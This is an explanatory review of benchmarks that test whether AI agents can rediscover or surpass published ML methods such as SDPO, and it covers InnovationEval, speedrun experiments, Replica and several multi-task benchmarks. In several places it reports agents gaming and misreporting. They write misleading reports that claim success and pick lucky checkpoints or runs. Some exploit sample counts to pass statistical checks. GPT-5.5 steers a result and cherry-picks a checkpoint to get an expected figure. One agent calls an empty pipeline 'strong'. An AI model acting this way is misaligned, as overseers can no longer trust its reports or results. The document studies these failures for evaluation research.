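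The 29.7% on RSI Bench and Sol's 15% on InnovationEval are not directly comparable. RSI Bench divides an agent's improvement by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, whereas InnovationEval divides it by the improvement that human researchers made. On RSI Bench's scale, SDPO's own gain over GRPO on LiveCodeBench would score only 13%, and an agent that achieved 15% of that gain would score 2%. The baselines also differ. In one RSI Bench example, the baseline solves just 11% of the problems, which leaves standard methods much more room for improvement than a well-tuned baseline does. Agents fall well short on both tests, but comparing the percentages doesn't show how much the newer models have improved.

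The small number of attempts is a more serious weakness. Research success is partly luck, so an agent that usually fails may sometimes find the right idea. If two models could each match SDPO in half of their attempts, both would still fail a quarter of the time when given one attempt each. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 10%, evaluators would need to see 29 failures in a row. At 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, that would take 87,000 GPU-hours for one model.

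The test shows more than whether an agent passed or failed. If agents often succeeded, some of the failures would probably be near misses, with promising methods that needed more time or better settings. But Fable 5 and Sol both finished close to the baseline, and both turned to repeating runs when their ideas stopped working. Two similar failures by models from different companies make a high success rate unlikely, though the results are consistent with a rate of one in ten.

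A success rate of one in ten could still be valuable to a company with enough processors to run ten agents and keep the best method. But the agents' misleading write-ups would make the best method hard to identify, because all ten reports would claim success. If the company simply picked the method with the highest score, it would repeat the agents' own mistake on a larger scale.

Owen and Bye had to cut off the internet to keep SDPO hidden, and some researchers may object that nobody does research without access to the literature. The agents still remembered much of the earlier literature from training, and Sol apparently drew on earlier methods. But the agents could not look up a half-remembered detail or find a paper they had never absorbed. An offline library of papers from before January 2026 would restore most of that ability without revealing SDPO.

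Access to papers probably wouldn't have changed the outcome much, judging by an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents with open web access did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions but made no substantial progress towards answering them. Research & Development World reported that the human researchers who had worked on the same questions gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Those questions were more open-ended than beating a baseline, so the comparison is loose.

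The hardest objection to answer is that Owen and Bye picked SDPO after it had succeeded and didn't count any failed human attempts at the same problem. InnovationEval may therefore show only that an agent is worse than the winning team, not worse than human researchers in general.

It is also unclear whether the agents and the humans had similar resources. Hübotter and colleagues report 30 results in their main table for science and tool use, one for each combination of five tasks, two models and three training methods. At 24 GPU-hours a run, these results took at least 720 GPU-hours, or 2,160 if each is an average of three runs. The searches for good settings and the LiveCodeBench experiments used more, so the whole paper almost certainly took more than the 3,000 GPU-hours that each agent had. But much of that computing went into demonstrating a method that the team had already found, and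 an agent can stop as soon as it has a method that works.

Owen and Bye asked whether an agent can produce an innovation comparable to a published one, and the best defense of the design is that answering this doesn't require a comparison with a typical human. Companies that hope to automate research want results that advance the field, which the average unsuccessful project doesn't produce. To learn how agents compare with ordinary researchers, evaluators would have to give several people the same codebase, baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, withhold the SDPO paper, and record every result, including failures. Finding qualified volunteers who hadn't already heard of SDPO would now be difficult.

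## Results when the agent already knows the method

A known-answer run, in which the agent starts with the method, helps show whether Fable 5 and Sol did badly on InnovationEval for lack of ideas or because they couldn't make them work. As a rough model, write q for the chance that an agent thinks of a method as good as the target, and e for the share of the gain it achieves once it has such a method. Then

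expected share without the paper ≈ q · e

This ignores anything the agent gains from lesser ideas. A known-answer run measures e, and if e is 50%, even an agent with perfect ideas achieves only half of the human gain.

### InnovationEval with the paper known

Neither of the newer models that Owen and Bye tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, matched the SDPO paper's result. The paper was probably in their training data, which should have made the task easier.

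Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO or any other earlier work, although it had searched the starting codebase for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorization.

Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, but that change contributed little to its score.

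In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the paper's full text. This is the most informative of the three cases because the same model had found no improvement without the paper. Owen and Bye expected the full text to help more than a partial memory, but Fable 5 also fell short of the original result. They conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

That conclusion is plausible, but the runs may understate how well these models can implement a known method. The task asked for a new technique, so a model that recognized SDPO would break the instruction by copying it openly. That might be why Astra built only part of SDPO and didn't name it. An agent told to reproduce the paper might do better.

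The published score is also an uncertain target, since SDPO did less well against GRPO when Li and colleagues reran its science experiments. An agent that misses the published score therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Running the original team's code on the agent's hardware would show what score is achievable there.

### The speedrun with hints

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, ran the human-written code themselves. Their benchmark uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small, 124-million-parameter copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 in a series of 21 records.

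In each task, an agent gets the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The researchers left out one record that came only from upgrading the software library PyTorch, leaving 19 tasks. The score is the share of the new record's time savings that the agent recovers, so an agent that saves half as much training time as the record did scores 50%. When the researchers ran the human records on their own machines, the times almost exactly matched the published ones, so different hardware cannot explain a shortfall.

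The agents received either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a description in prose, and a "mini-paper" summarizing it in the style of a research paper. The researchers had a language model draft the hints, then checked and corrected them by hand. They tested four models with five search procedures, which differed in how an agent chose between debugging a failed script, improving its best one, and starting over. The table gives the range of average scores across the five procedures.

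| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% on average. The best result with hints was 46%, from o3-mini with all three. The hints therefore raised o3-mini's result by at least 26 percentage points, but it failed to recover the remaining 54% even when told what to change. This breakdown is only approximate, because the records were public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

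The hints closest to code helped o3-mini most. Pseudocode helped it much more than a mini-paper describing the same change. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model tried to implement complicated changes and produced buggy code. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged and so avoided breaking it.

More information didn't always help. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch component released in August 2024, which may have been after the knowledge cutoffs of two of the models. When the models were given an explanation of FlexAttention with usage examples, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 9% to 7%.

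Errors also accumulated in another experiment, where o3-mini had all the hints but had to build each record on its own previous script instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60% of the second speedup, so most of the drop came from building on its own earlier code. Later experiments in a long research project also rely on earlier code.

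### Newer agents on the speedrun

These models are now far behind the frontier, and agents have since gone from failing to copy speedrun records to setting some. As of April 2026, the public list of records credited four recent ones to AI agents (METR, 2026). The competition also has practical relevance. METR noted that the Muon optimizer, a human contribution to the speedrun, had been used in large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

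*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) describes two weeks of work by agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They competed on the optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of minutes and restricts changes mainly to the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), its schedules and the starting weights. Over about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, with Opus reaching 2,930.

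Prime Intellect's later and broader experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs with 18 models. The company suspected that its earlier agents had focused too much on other people's published submissions, so it cut off internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew that a better method existed, but received no hints. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best human result of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

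None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. The agents mostly chose and combined ideas they could have known from training. According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and how they ran experiments set them apart. These were not strictly known-answer runs, though, and they did not repeat the 2025 benchmark.

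Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization step because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline changes with three random seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 got its best result so far by retuning a setting it had set aside. Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

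Some agents also worked out how to get more information from each run. In 42 of the runs, they discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors are not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed removes much of the noise. If results have standard deviation σ_s between seeds and σ_r between repeats on one seed, and each seed affects both recipes equally, using the same seed reduces the variance of the measured difference from 2(σ_s² + σ_r²) to 2σ_r². When σ_r is a quarter of σ_s, an agent needs only one-seventeenth as many runs to detect the same difference.

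The rules made it hard to win by luck. To claim a record, an agent had to run its recipe eight times on seeds it couldn't choose, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that chance would produce about one time in a thousand. Prime Intellect introduced such rules after agents in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Fable 5 had searched for lucky checkpoints in InnovationEval, but under these rules, which wouldn't have rewarded that, it still achieved most of the improvement humans had made. The tasks differ too much to credit the rules alone for the difference, and Prime Intellect also favored good runs by launching several per model and continuing the best one.

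### Replica and Faraday

If the weakness lies in running experiments, training might reduce it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the company Inherent trained an agent called Faraday to test this. They built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. Faraday trained on 242 machine learning tasks, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

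In each task, the agent must recreate one results figure from a paper. It gets internet access, 60 minutes, one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor, and a copy of the paper with that figure blacked out. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent has to design a smaller experiment that tests the same claim.

This makes grading difficult, since a faithful small experiment may produce a figure that looks different from the original. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a grading guide without seeing the hidden figure. A second model, GPT-5.5, then spends ten minutes inspecting the agent's code, its record of commands and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It gives scores between 0 and 1 for the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity.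 The overall score is the average of these five.

The researchers compared this judge's rankings with those of people who had a PhD or were working towards one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, two rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. The judge and the human experts had a τ of 0.19, meaning they agreed on about 60% of pairs, while the experts had a τ of 0.30 with one another, or 65% of pairs. Both figures are low, but the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed.

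Faraday is a version of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. Falck and colleagues trained it with a variant of GRPO. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and the judge scored each attempt three times to reduce noise. The judge also estimated how much each step contributed, and training gave more weight to the important steps. This addresses the same weakness of GRPO as SDPO does, but assigns credit to steps in a project instead of to tokens.

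On the tasks it trained on, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 73% of the time. On the held-out science tasks, it beat both 60% of the time, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The judge that scored these comparisons also supplied Faraday's training rewards, so part of this lead may come from learning to score well with that judge. Human experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers chose cases where the judge gave it a large lead. They say these comparisons cannot show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

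Still, the design separates the agent's skill at directing and checking work from the assistant's coding ability, which the other tests mix together. The original Qwen model, with the same scaffold and coding assistant, was the weakest agent. Training therefore improved the instructions that the assistant received and the checks on its work. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds gave no comparable improvement.

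One task was to show that a type of neural network could learn precise timing. Training failed at first, and Faraday's coding assistant proposed building the network by hand instead. Faraday stopped the assistant and found a training recipe that worked. On the same task, GPT-5.5, working alone, used the starting weights and extra training objectives to steer the network toward the desired behavior, then picked a checkpoint that showed the expected result. It produced a figure without properly testing whether the network could learn precise timing.

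"Making an idea work" therefore includes judgment as well as programming, because an agent has to decide what would count as a test of the idea and avoid shortcuts. It is less certain that this judgment also helps with new research. The judge ranked Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 imaginary variants of the papers, which had a different data set or claim, but no human study has validated the judge on such variants.

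### Why a known method can still fail

Too small a budget is the easiest explanation to rule out for SDPO, because 3,000 GPU-hours are enough for more than a hundred runs of the original science recipe. Replica's budget is deliberately too small for many of the original experiments. Every agent scored lower there on more recent papers, but the trend doesn't show whether this is because those papers need more computing power or because the models have read less about them, and it could be either.

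Missing details explain the results of Astra and Fable 5.1, which worked from memory, better than those of Fable 5, which had the text. The SDPO paper includes pseudocode and specifies how fast the teacher should change. An agent that forgot to slow the teacher down would see SDPO score below GRPO and could easily conclude that it was a bad method.

With the published noise on LiveCodeBench, the difference between one run of SDPO and one of GRPO has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 point. A method with a true lead of one point would lose the comparison about one time in six, but noise could hardly hide a lead as large as SDPO's. Several negative experiments with SDPO therefore suggest a bug, a missing part or unsuitable settings, unless the agent tested SDPO on a problem where it does no better, as with biology in the original paper. More repeats of the same code wouldn't have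 helped Fable 5.1, which decided to give up. It needed to find out why a method that had worked for others was failing.

The need for many tuning runs probably explains more of the speedrun results, where progress consists of many small gains. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, or 41% of the human improvement, and took 8.7 days to reach 82%. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, so they ran more experiments and also used them better.

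Evaluators cannot tell from the final result alone whether Fable 5, given the SDPO paper, made a coding error, used poor settings or chose a bad experiment. They could find out by providing the method in stages: the paper, then the exact settings, then the original code with only the loss function removed, and finally the complete code. A jump in the score after the agent received the exact settings would suggest that its tuning was the problem. A jump after it received the partial code would suggest an error in its implementation outside the loss function. If the agent ran the complete code correctly and still missed the published score, the evaluators would have to question that score.

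## Benchmarks that hide the methods of many papers

InnovationEval compares agents with a single human method, so a poor result may partly reflect something peculiar to SDPO. Other benchmarks apply the same comparison to many research problems, with less computing time for each. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2025), an early example, used seven machine learning research competitions. The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

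Four newer benchmarks cover between 5 and 140 problems each. ResearchGym and InnovatorBench are full rediscovery tests because the evaluators remove a published method from its code. In MLS-Bench, the agent sees the best human methods and has to find a better one. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent gets a working training algorithm to improve, and the evaluators hide only the final test.

### How the evaluators build the tasks

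To build *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) started with 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract practical facts about each paper, such as whether its code was public and how much memory it needed. Automatic filters left 90 papers, and they chose five of these by hand. The topics are learning new categories without forgetting old ones, splitting materials science text into tokens, matching images with text, explaining predictions about time series, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. The five papers are divided into 39 sub-tasks, mostly different data sets or settings for the same method.

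For each paper, the evaluators deleted the new method from the code and kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines. They then put the method back to check that it still came close to its published scores. Without this check, an agent might fail only because the evaluators had damaged the code while removing the method.

The agents could search the web, unlike those in InnovationEval. Garikaparthi and colleagues limited the search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses where the papers or their code might appear. Each run had 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor and $10 to spend on the language model.

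*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 20 tasks taken from 14 papers about language models. The agent has to collect, filter or augment training data, design a loss or a reward function, or build a scaffold. Thirteen people prepared the tasks, spending three days to two weeks on each. They removed the main new idea from the code and deleted the version history so that an agent couldn't recover the idea from it. Most tasks allow 24 or 48 hours on eight GPUs (up to 384 GPU-hours). The agent can submit several times and sees its score after each submission. It has internet access only for tasks that involve collecting or augmenting data.

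Both benchmarks depend on the hidden methods being new to the models. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this dependence in *MLS-Bench* by giving the agent complete code for at least three human methods, including the best they could reproduce. Merely recalling the best published method then doesn't help the agent, because it has to beat that method. The benchmark's 140 tasks cover 12 areas, including language models, robotics and climate prediction, and each task concerns one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function.

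Lyu and colleagues lock the rest of the code so that a higher score has to come from that component. They also cap the size of the submitted model where size could help. When they removed the cap in an experiment, some agents beat the best human methods just by making their models bigger. An agent can take 20 actions, including at most three tests, and cannot search the web. The whole benchmark takes 704.7 hours on an Nvidia H100, or about five hours per task.

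*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. Five cover language-model post-training: fine-tuning, multi-turn reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation, reward modeling and preference optimization. The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 and may rewrite anything except the evaluation. It then submits only its code, which the evaluators run from the beginning for up to 12 hours.

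During its four hours, the agent can measure its progress only with a substitute test that takes less compute. In the on-policy distillation task, for example, it can test its model on MATH-500 problems, but the evaluators score the final model on the AIME. The agent therefore cannot repeat training runs until one comes out well, as Fable 5 and Sol did in InnovationEval. When the four hours end, only the agent's code is carried forward, not any model it trained.

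### What the scores mean

GPT-5 ran three times on each of five papers in ResearchGym and beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. These figures are more informative than the benchmark's main score, which divides the agent's result by the human result without subtracting the baseline.

In the task on learning new categories, the baseline reached an accuracy of 86.75%, the human method 88.01% and GPT-5's best run 80.42%. Dividing by the human method's accuracy gives GPT-5 a seemingly high score of 91%, but it gives the unmodified baseline almost 99%. As a share of the human method's gain over the baseline, GPT-5's result is about −500%, because it lost about five times as much accuracy as the human method gained.

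GPT-5's one success, in the time-series task, came from only one of the two versions of the test that evaluators used to score explanations. On the first version, the baseline scored 0.448, the human method 0.463 and the agent 0.589, so the agent's gain over the baseline was more than nine times the human method's. On the second, the baseline scored 0.573, the human method 0.602 and the agent only 0.525. The agent's average is still higher than the human method's, so the win counts under the benchmark's rules. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that the agent's method was new and differed from the one they had withheld. However, because it fell below the baseline on the second version, it may suit the first version of the test more than the underlying problem.

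On InnovatorBench, the baseline scores 0 points and the human solution about 80. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.0, GPT-5 12.0, GLM-4.5 11.9 and Kimi K2 5.4. In five of the 80 combinations of model and task, however, the agent scored above 80. GPT-5 got two of these scores, 92.5 and 87.8, on tasks from one 2024 paper about visual reasoning, which it may have seen in training. Wu and colleagues attribute these scores to robust code that retried failed requests and enforced a strict answer format.

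None of the five came from the loss and reward tasks, which are the closest to SDPO and where the highest score was 34.4. Wu and colleagues explain that mistakes do less harm in work on data, since a model can still learn from a data set with some bad examples, whereas a small error in a loss function can ruin the whole training run.

The human score on MLS-Bench is 42.6. For each measurement, the worst human method supplied gets 0 and the best gets 50, and the total is below 50 because no single method is best on every measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8. Opus beat the human score in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization, with 50.1 to 41.3 in optimization.

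Lyu and colleagues test each method in at least three settings and combine the results with a geometric mean, so one poor result lowers the combined score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.42 but a geometric mean of 0.26. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works on one data set.

On AI4AI-Bench, a model that knows nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above the baseline, the formula is

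score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline)

The average over all attempts was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 0.191. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or submitted nothing usable.

Chi and colleagues emphasize how far these numbers are from 1, but a human innovation would also score far below 1, as on RSI Bench. SDPO's gain over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, for example, would score 0.216. An average of 0.250 is therefore not obviously a poor result, and the spread across tasks better shows what the agents achieved.

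Almost every agent improved results on the pruning task, where the original method removes weights from a model without any further training. The agents could add training, and the best cut the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) from 53.4 to 13.0. They had much less room to improve on-policy distillation, the method closest to SDPO. Only five of 29 attempts beat the baseline on that task. The best scored 44.9% against the baseline's 43.6%, and the best of 29 attempts usually benefits from some luck. In supervised fine-tuning, two attempts beat the baseline, the better one by about one percentage point.

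### A hidden successor to GRPO

One InnovatorBench task closely resembles InnovationEval. The hidden method is DAPO, a published improvement on GRPO, and the agent has to improve GRPO with its own method. The agent trains a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on math problems and may change only the code that computes the advantages and the loss. It has 48 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and each training run can take at most 24 hours.

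The agent's instructions are to fix "entropy collapse", in which the model's probabilities concentrate on a few answers early in training and it stops producing alternatives. This harms GRPO training because a group of identical answers provides no learning signal. The final score is the accuracy score multiplied by the entropy score, so an agent has to do well on both.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.5 after more than ten hours. GPT-5 finished with 0.1 after 16 hours, although one of its earlier submissions had scored 8.2. GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 scored zero. These agents did badly even though someone had already diagnosed the problem for them, and diagnosis is often a large part of the research.

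Wu and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4 a hint that described the human solution. Its score rose to 29.4, with a best submission of 37.4. They estimate that an experienced researcher who followed such a hint would get about 80% of the score. So Sonnet 4 seems to have lacked both the idea and the skill to carry it out, as Owen and Bye later concluded about Fable 5. There was only one run with the hint and one without, so exactly how much each weakness lowered the score is uncertain.

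Across all 20 tasks, though, the hints lowered Sonnet 4's average from 24.0 to 13.9. They helped with losses and rewards but hurt elsewhere. On a task to create training data about how people's beliefs and feelings change over time, the agent scored 86.3 with its own approach and 5.0 with the hint. Wu and colleagues found that the agent often failed to implement the human solution, whereas the simpler approaches it chose itself at least worked.

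Garikaparthi and colleagues saw similar failures when they told GPT-5 the central idea of each hidden method. In the task on reusing past experience, the agent described the idea correctly and planned to train a generator that would produce artificial experience. The generator never produced any, so the store for it was empty at every checkpoint, though the agent wrote during the run that its pipeline was in a "strong state". The agent scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the human method.

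### Replacing GRPO with imitation learning

The most successful post-training submissions on AI4AI-Bench dropped reinforcement learning. The task was to train Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck. Before training, the model solved 60 of the 512 test boards. The original code trains it with GRPO for about 46 minutes, after which it solves 87.

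GRPO has trouble with this task for the same reason that motivated SDPO. If the model has a 12% chance of solving any board, as its starting score suggests, and plays each board eight times, it will fail all eight attempts on about 36% of boards (0.88⁸). Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, a group of eight failures gives GRPO no training signal. The share of such groups is even higher if some boards are much harder than others. When the model does win, the reward comes at the end of a long series of moves and doesn't show which of them mattered.

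Several agents noticed that they didn't need the model to discover good moves by trial and error. Sokoban has fixed rules, so an ordinary search program can find the best solution to a small board. The agents generated large numbers of boards, labeled every position with its best move, and fine-tuned the model to predict that move. This is imitation learning, which gives the model a correct answer at every step instead of one uncertain reward per game.

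A model trained by plain imitation learns only from positions that a perfect player reaches, so after its first mistake it may face a position unlike any it has seen. One agent addressed this with DAgger, an established algorithm that lets the model play, collects the positions it reaches, and adds them to the training data with the right move for each.

Five submissions solved all 512 boards, three by Opus 5 and two by Sol. They used demonstrations that the agents had generated with their own code. This was within the rules, since the instructions prohibited only demonstrations from outside and described GRPO as just the reference method.

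The submissions solved Sokoban perfectly but did not improve GRPO. Their approach was not an invention, since imitation learning, DAgger and programs that solve Sokoban are all much older than the models that used them. It also depends on having a program that can find the best move, and no such program exists for most of the problems that developers use to train language models, such as writing software or proving theorems.

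The agents showed good judgment in questioning the method they had been given and recognizing that the task allowed a much easier one. But a rediscovery test is meant to measure whether agents can reinvent a particular method, so the evaluators would have to exclude the shortcut, for example by choosing a problem that no simple program can solve. Inventions seem to be rare on comparable tasks too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) studied seven models on 36 tasks and counted only 3 of the 252 best solutions as novel.

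Because the scale runs up to a perfect result, this one puzzle also strongly affects the rankings. Without it, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to 0.205 and Sol's from 0.191 to 0.148.

### More reasoning and more time

Chi and colleagues also varied the models' "effort" setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. They used a separate language model to classify whether each submission changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data. The other submissions changed only things like training length, learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. The share that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

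Only the GPT-5.6 models have the lowest setting, so the comparison partly mixes different models. But among the GPT-5.6 models alone, the score rose from 0.094 to 0.204. The median number of tests the agents ran in the four hours also rose, from 4 to 16, and the median cost of a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

Some of the gain from more effort came from agents finishing the job more often, rather than from better ideas. Nineteen submissions scored zero because they produced no usable model, and 12 of these came from the two lowest effort levels. More effort also helped agents attempt more ambitious changes. Submissions that changed how the model learns scored higher (0.226 against 0.126), but stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

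More effort did not always help the best model either. Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, with 0.288, and only 0.225 at maximum effort. The drop came from the Sokoban task, where Opus 5 solved every board at the three lower effort levels and fewer than a quarter of them at the two higher ones. On the other nine tasks, it did best at maximum effort, averaging 0.231 compared with 0.209 at medium. With only one attempt per task, it is unclear whether the agent moved away from imitation learning on Sokoban because of the higher effort or by chance.

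Extra time did little to help the older agents. GPT-5's progress on ResearchGym usually stopped after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave its best runs another 12 hours and another $10, the results didn't improve. GPT-5 spent much of the extra time on repeated attempts. Running more experiments in parallel didn't help either. In one run, GPT-5 started three training jobs at once, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed, and canceled all three after 52 minutes.

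Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake in the same benchmark when it kept checking a log file for eight hours after its training run had crashed. It noticed that the file's timestamp had stopped changing and suggested that the output "may be buffered". On InnovatorBench, by contrast, an agent stopped a sound training run that needed about ten hours, although it had 21 hours left.

Those agents needed to keep working more than they needed a bigger budget. Working longer does help on InnovatorBench, where the agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results, compared with about 1.75 hours on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published papers.

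Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents can manage a research budget. In five pretraining tasks, the agents normally get three full-size tests, with models of 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues let the agents divide the computing time of the first two as they liked, across up to 20 tests and models as small as 51 million parameters. A human researcher would welcome this freedom, because small models can rule out bad ideas with little computing time. Of the five agents, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse.

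They also tried methods that search automatically through many variants of a solution. These maintained or raised scores in the settings available to the search, but scores in a hidden setting fell. An agent with a large budget and one fixed test could likewise improve on that test while getting worse elsewhere, so a longer experiment needs a better-protected final evaluation.

### Many small tasks or one large one

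The table compares the budgets and the best overall results. The scores use different scales, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget per attempt | What is hidden | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | 5 papers, 39 sub-tasks | 12 hours on one A100 | The paper's method | GPT-5 beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs |
| InnovatorBench | 20 | Mostly 24–48 hours on eight GPUs | The paper's method | Claude Sonnet 4: 24.0 (human solution about 80) |
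| MLS-Bench | 140 | 3 tests, about 5 H100-hours | No method, since the agent sees the best human ones | Claude Opus 4.6: 36.0 (human 42.6) |
| AI4AI-Bench | 10 | 4 hours on one B300, then up to 12 for the final run | The final evaluation | Claude Opus 5: 0.250 (baseline 0.1, perfect 1) |

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Wu and colleagues presented InnovatorBench at a conference in 2026 with results for the same four models from 2025. MLS-Bench remains in use through a selection of 30 tasks that needs only 99.2 H100-hours. *JANUS* (October 2026), a paper about a new research agent, used this selection as its main benchmark.

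The main benefit of using many tasks is that one unusual task affects the result less. Opus 5's scores at medium effort on AI4AI-Bench ranged from 0.095 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so a result from one randomly chosen task would have depended mostly on which task it was. An average over n tasks has a standard error of 0.28/√n. With the benchmark's ten tasks this is about 0.09, which is still too large to distinguish most of the models. With 140 tasks of the same kind it would be about 0.02.

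Testing agents on many methods also shows which kinds of work they do well. InnovatorBench suggests that 2025 agents were better at preparing data than at designing losses, which an experiment with a single method couldn't have revealed. But adding tasks doesn't correct the selection bias they all share, because evaluators could only use problems with a numerical score and training runs short enough to fit the budget.

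Small compute budgets rule out some good methods. One of Hübotter and colleagues' science runs took 24 GPU-hours. A ResearchGym agent has 12 hours, enough for about half of such a run. An AI4AI-Bench agent has four hours and would probably not finish one, even on a faster processor. InnovatorBench usually allows 384 GPU-hours, enough for 16 runs, which is about an eighth of what InnovationEval allows. With so few runs, an agent can do little to repeat promising experiments and check whether the gains are real, or to find bugs that made good ideas look bad.

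A short trial or a small model can also favor the wrong method. SDPO, for example, starts slowly on some science tasks, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lyu and colleagues take the sensible precaution of using a smaller model only if the known methods still finish in their published order. This check would rule out Qwen2.5-1.5B if SDPO were one of those methods. But a model that passes the check could still underrate a new method, which is what the agent is supposed to find.

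A short time limit hides more about some agents than others. GPT-5 gained little from more than nine hours. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, so a one-day limit would have hidden that half. As agents get better at long projects, benchmarks with short time limits will increasingly underestimate them.

One InnovationEval attempt uses as much computing time as four complete passes through MLS-Bench, or about 18 through AI4AI-Bench. The many small tasks in those two benchmarks are a better use of that time for comparing models. However, they cannot show whether an agent could have produced SDPO, because they don't give it enough time to build the method, see it fail at first and find out why.

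## How evaluators tell invention from recall and recombination

An agent that beats the baseline may have remembered a published method, assembled one from known parts, or come up with something new, and all three can produce the same score. "New" can also mean that the agent hasn't yet tried the method in this run, that its training data didn't contain it, or that nobody has published it. Owen and Bye ask only for a method that is new to the model, so they have to work out what the model already knew.

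### An agent that arrived at GRPO

The blogger bigsnarfdude ran into this problem with two Claude agents and one graphics processor. The agents had to improve a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, the model solved 62.0% of them. The instructions didn't mention GRPO but listed three approaches that had failed. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, had run out of memory because it trains a second network to predict rewards. Without that network, PPO had been unstable. Fine-tuning on correct solutions had raised the score only to 64.1%.

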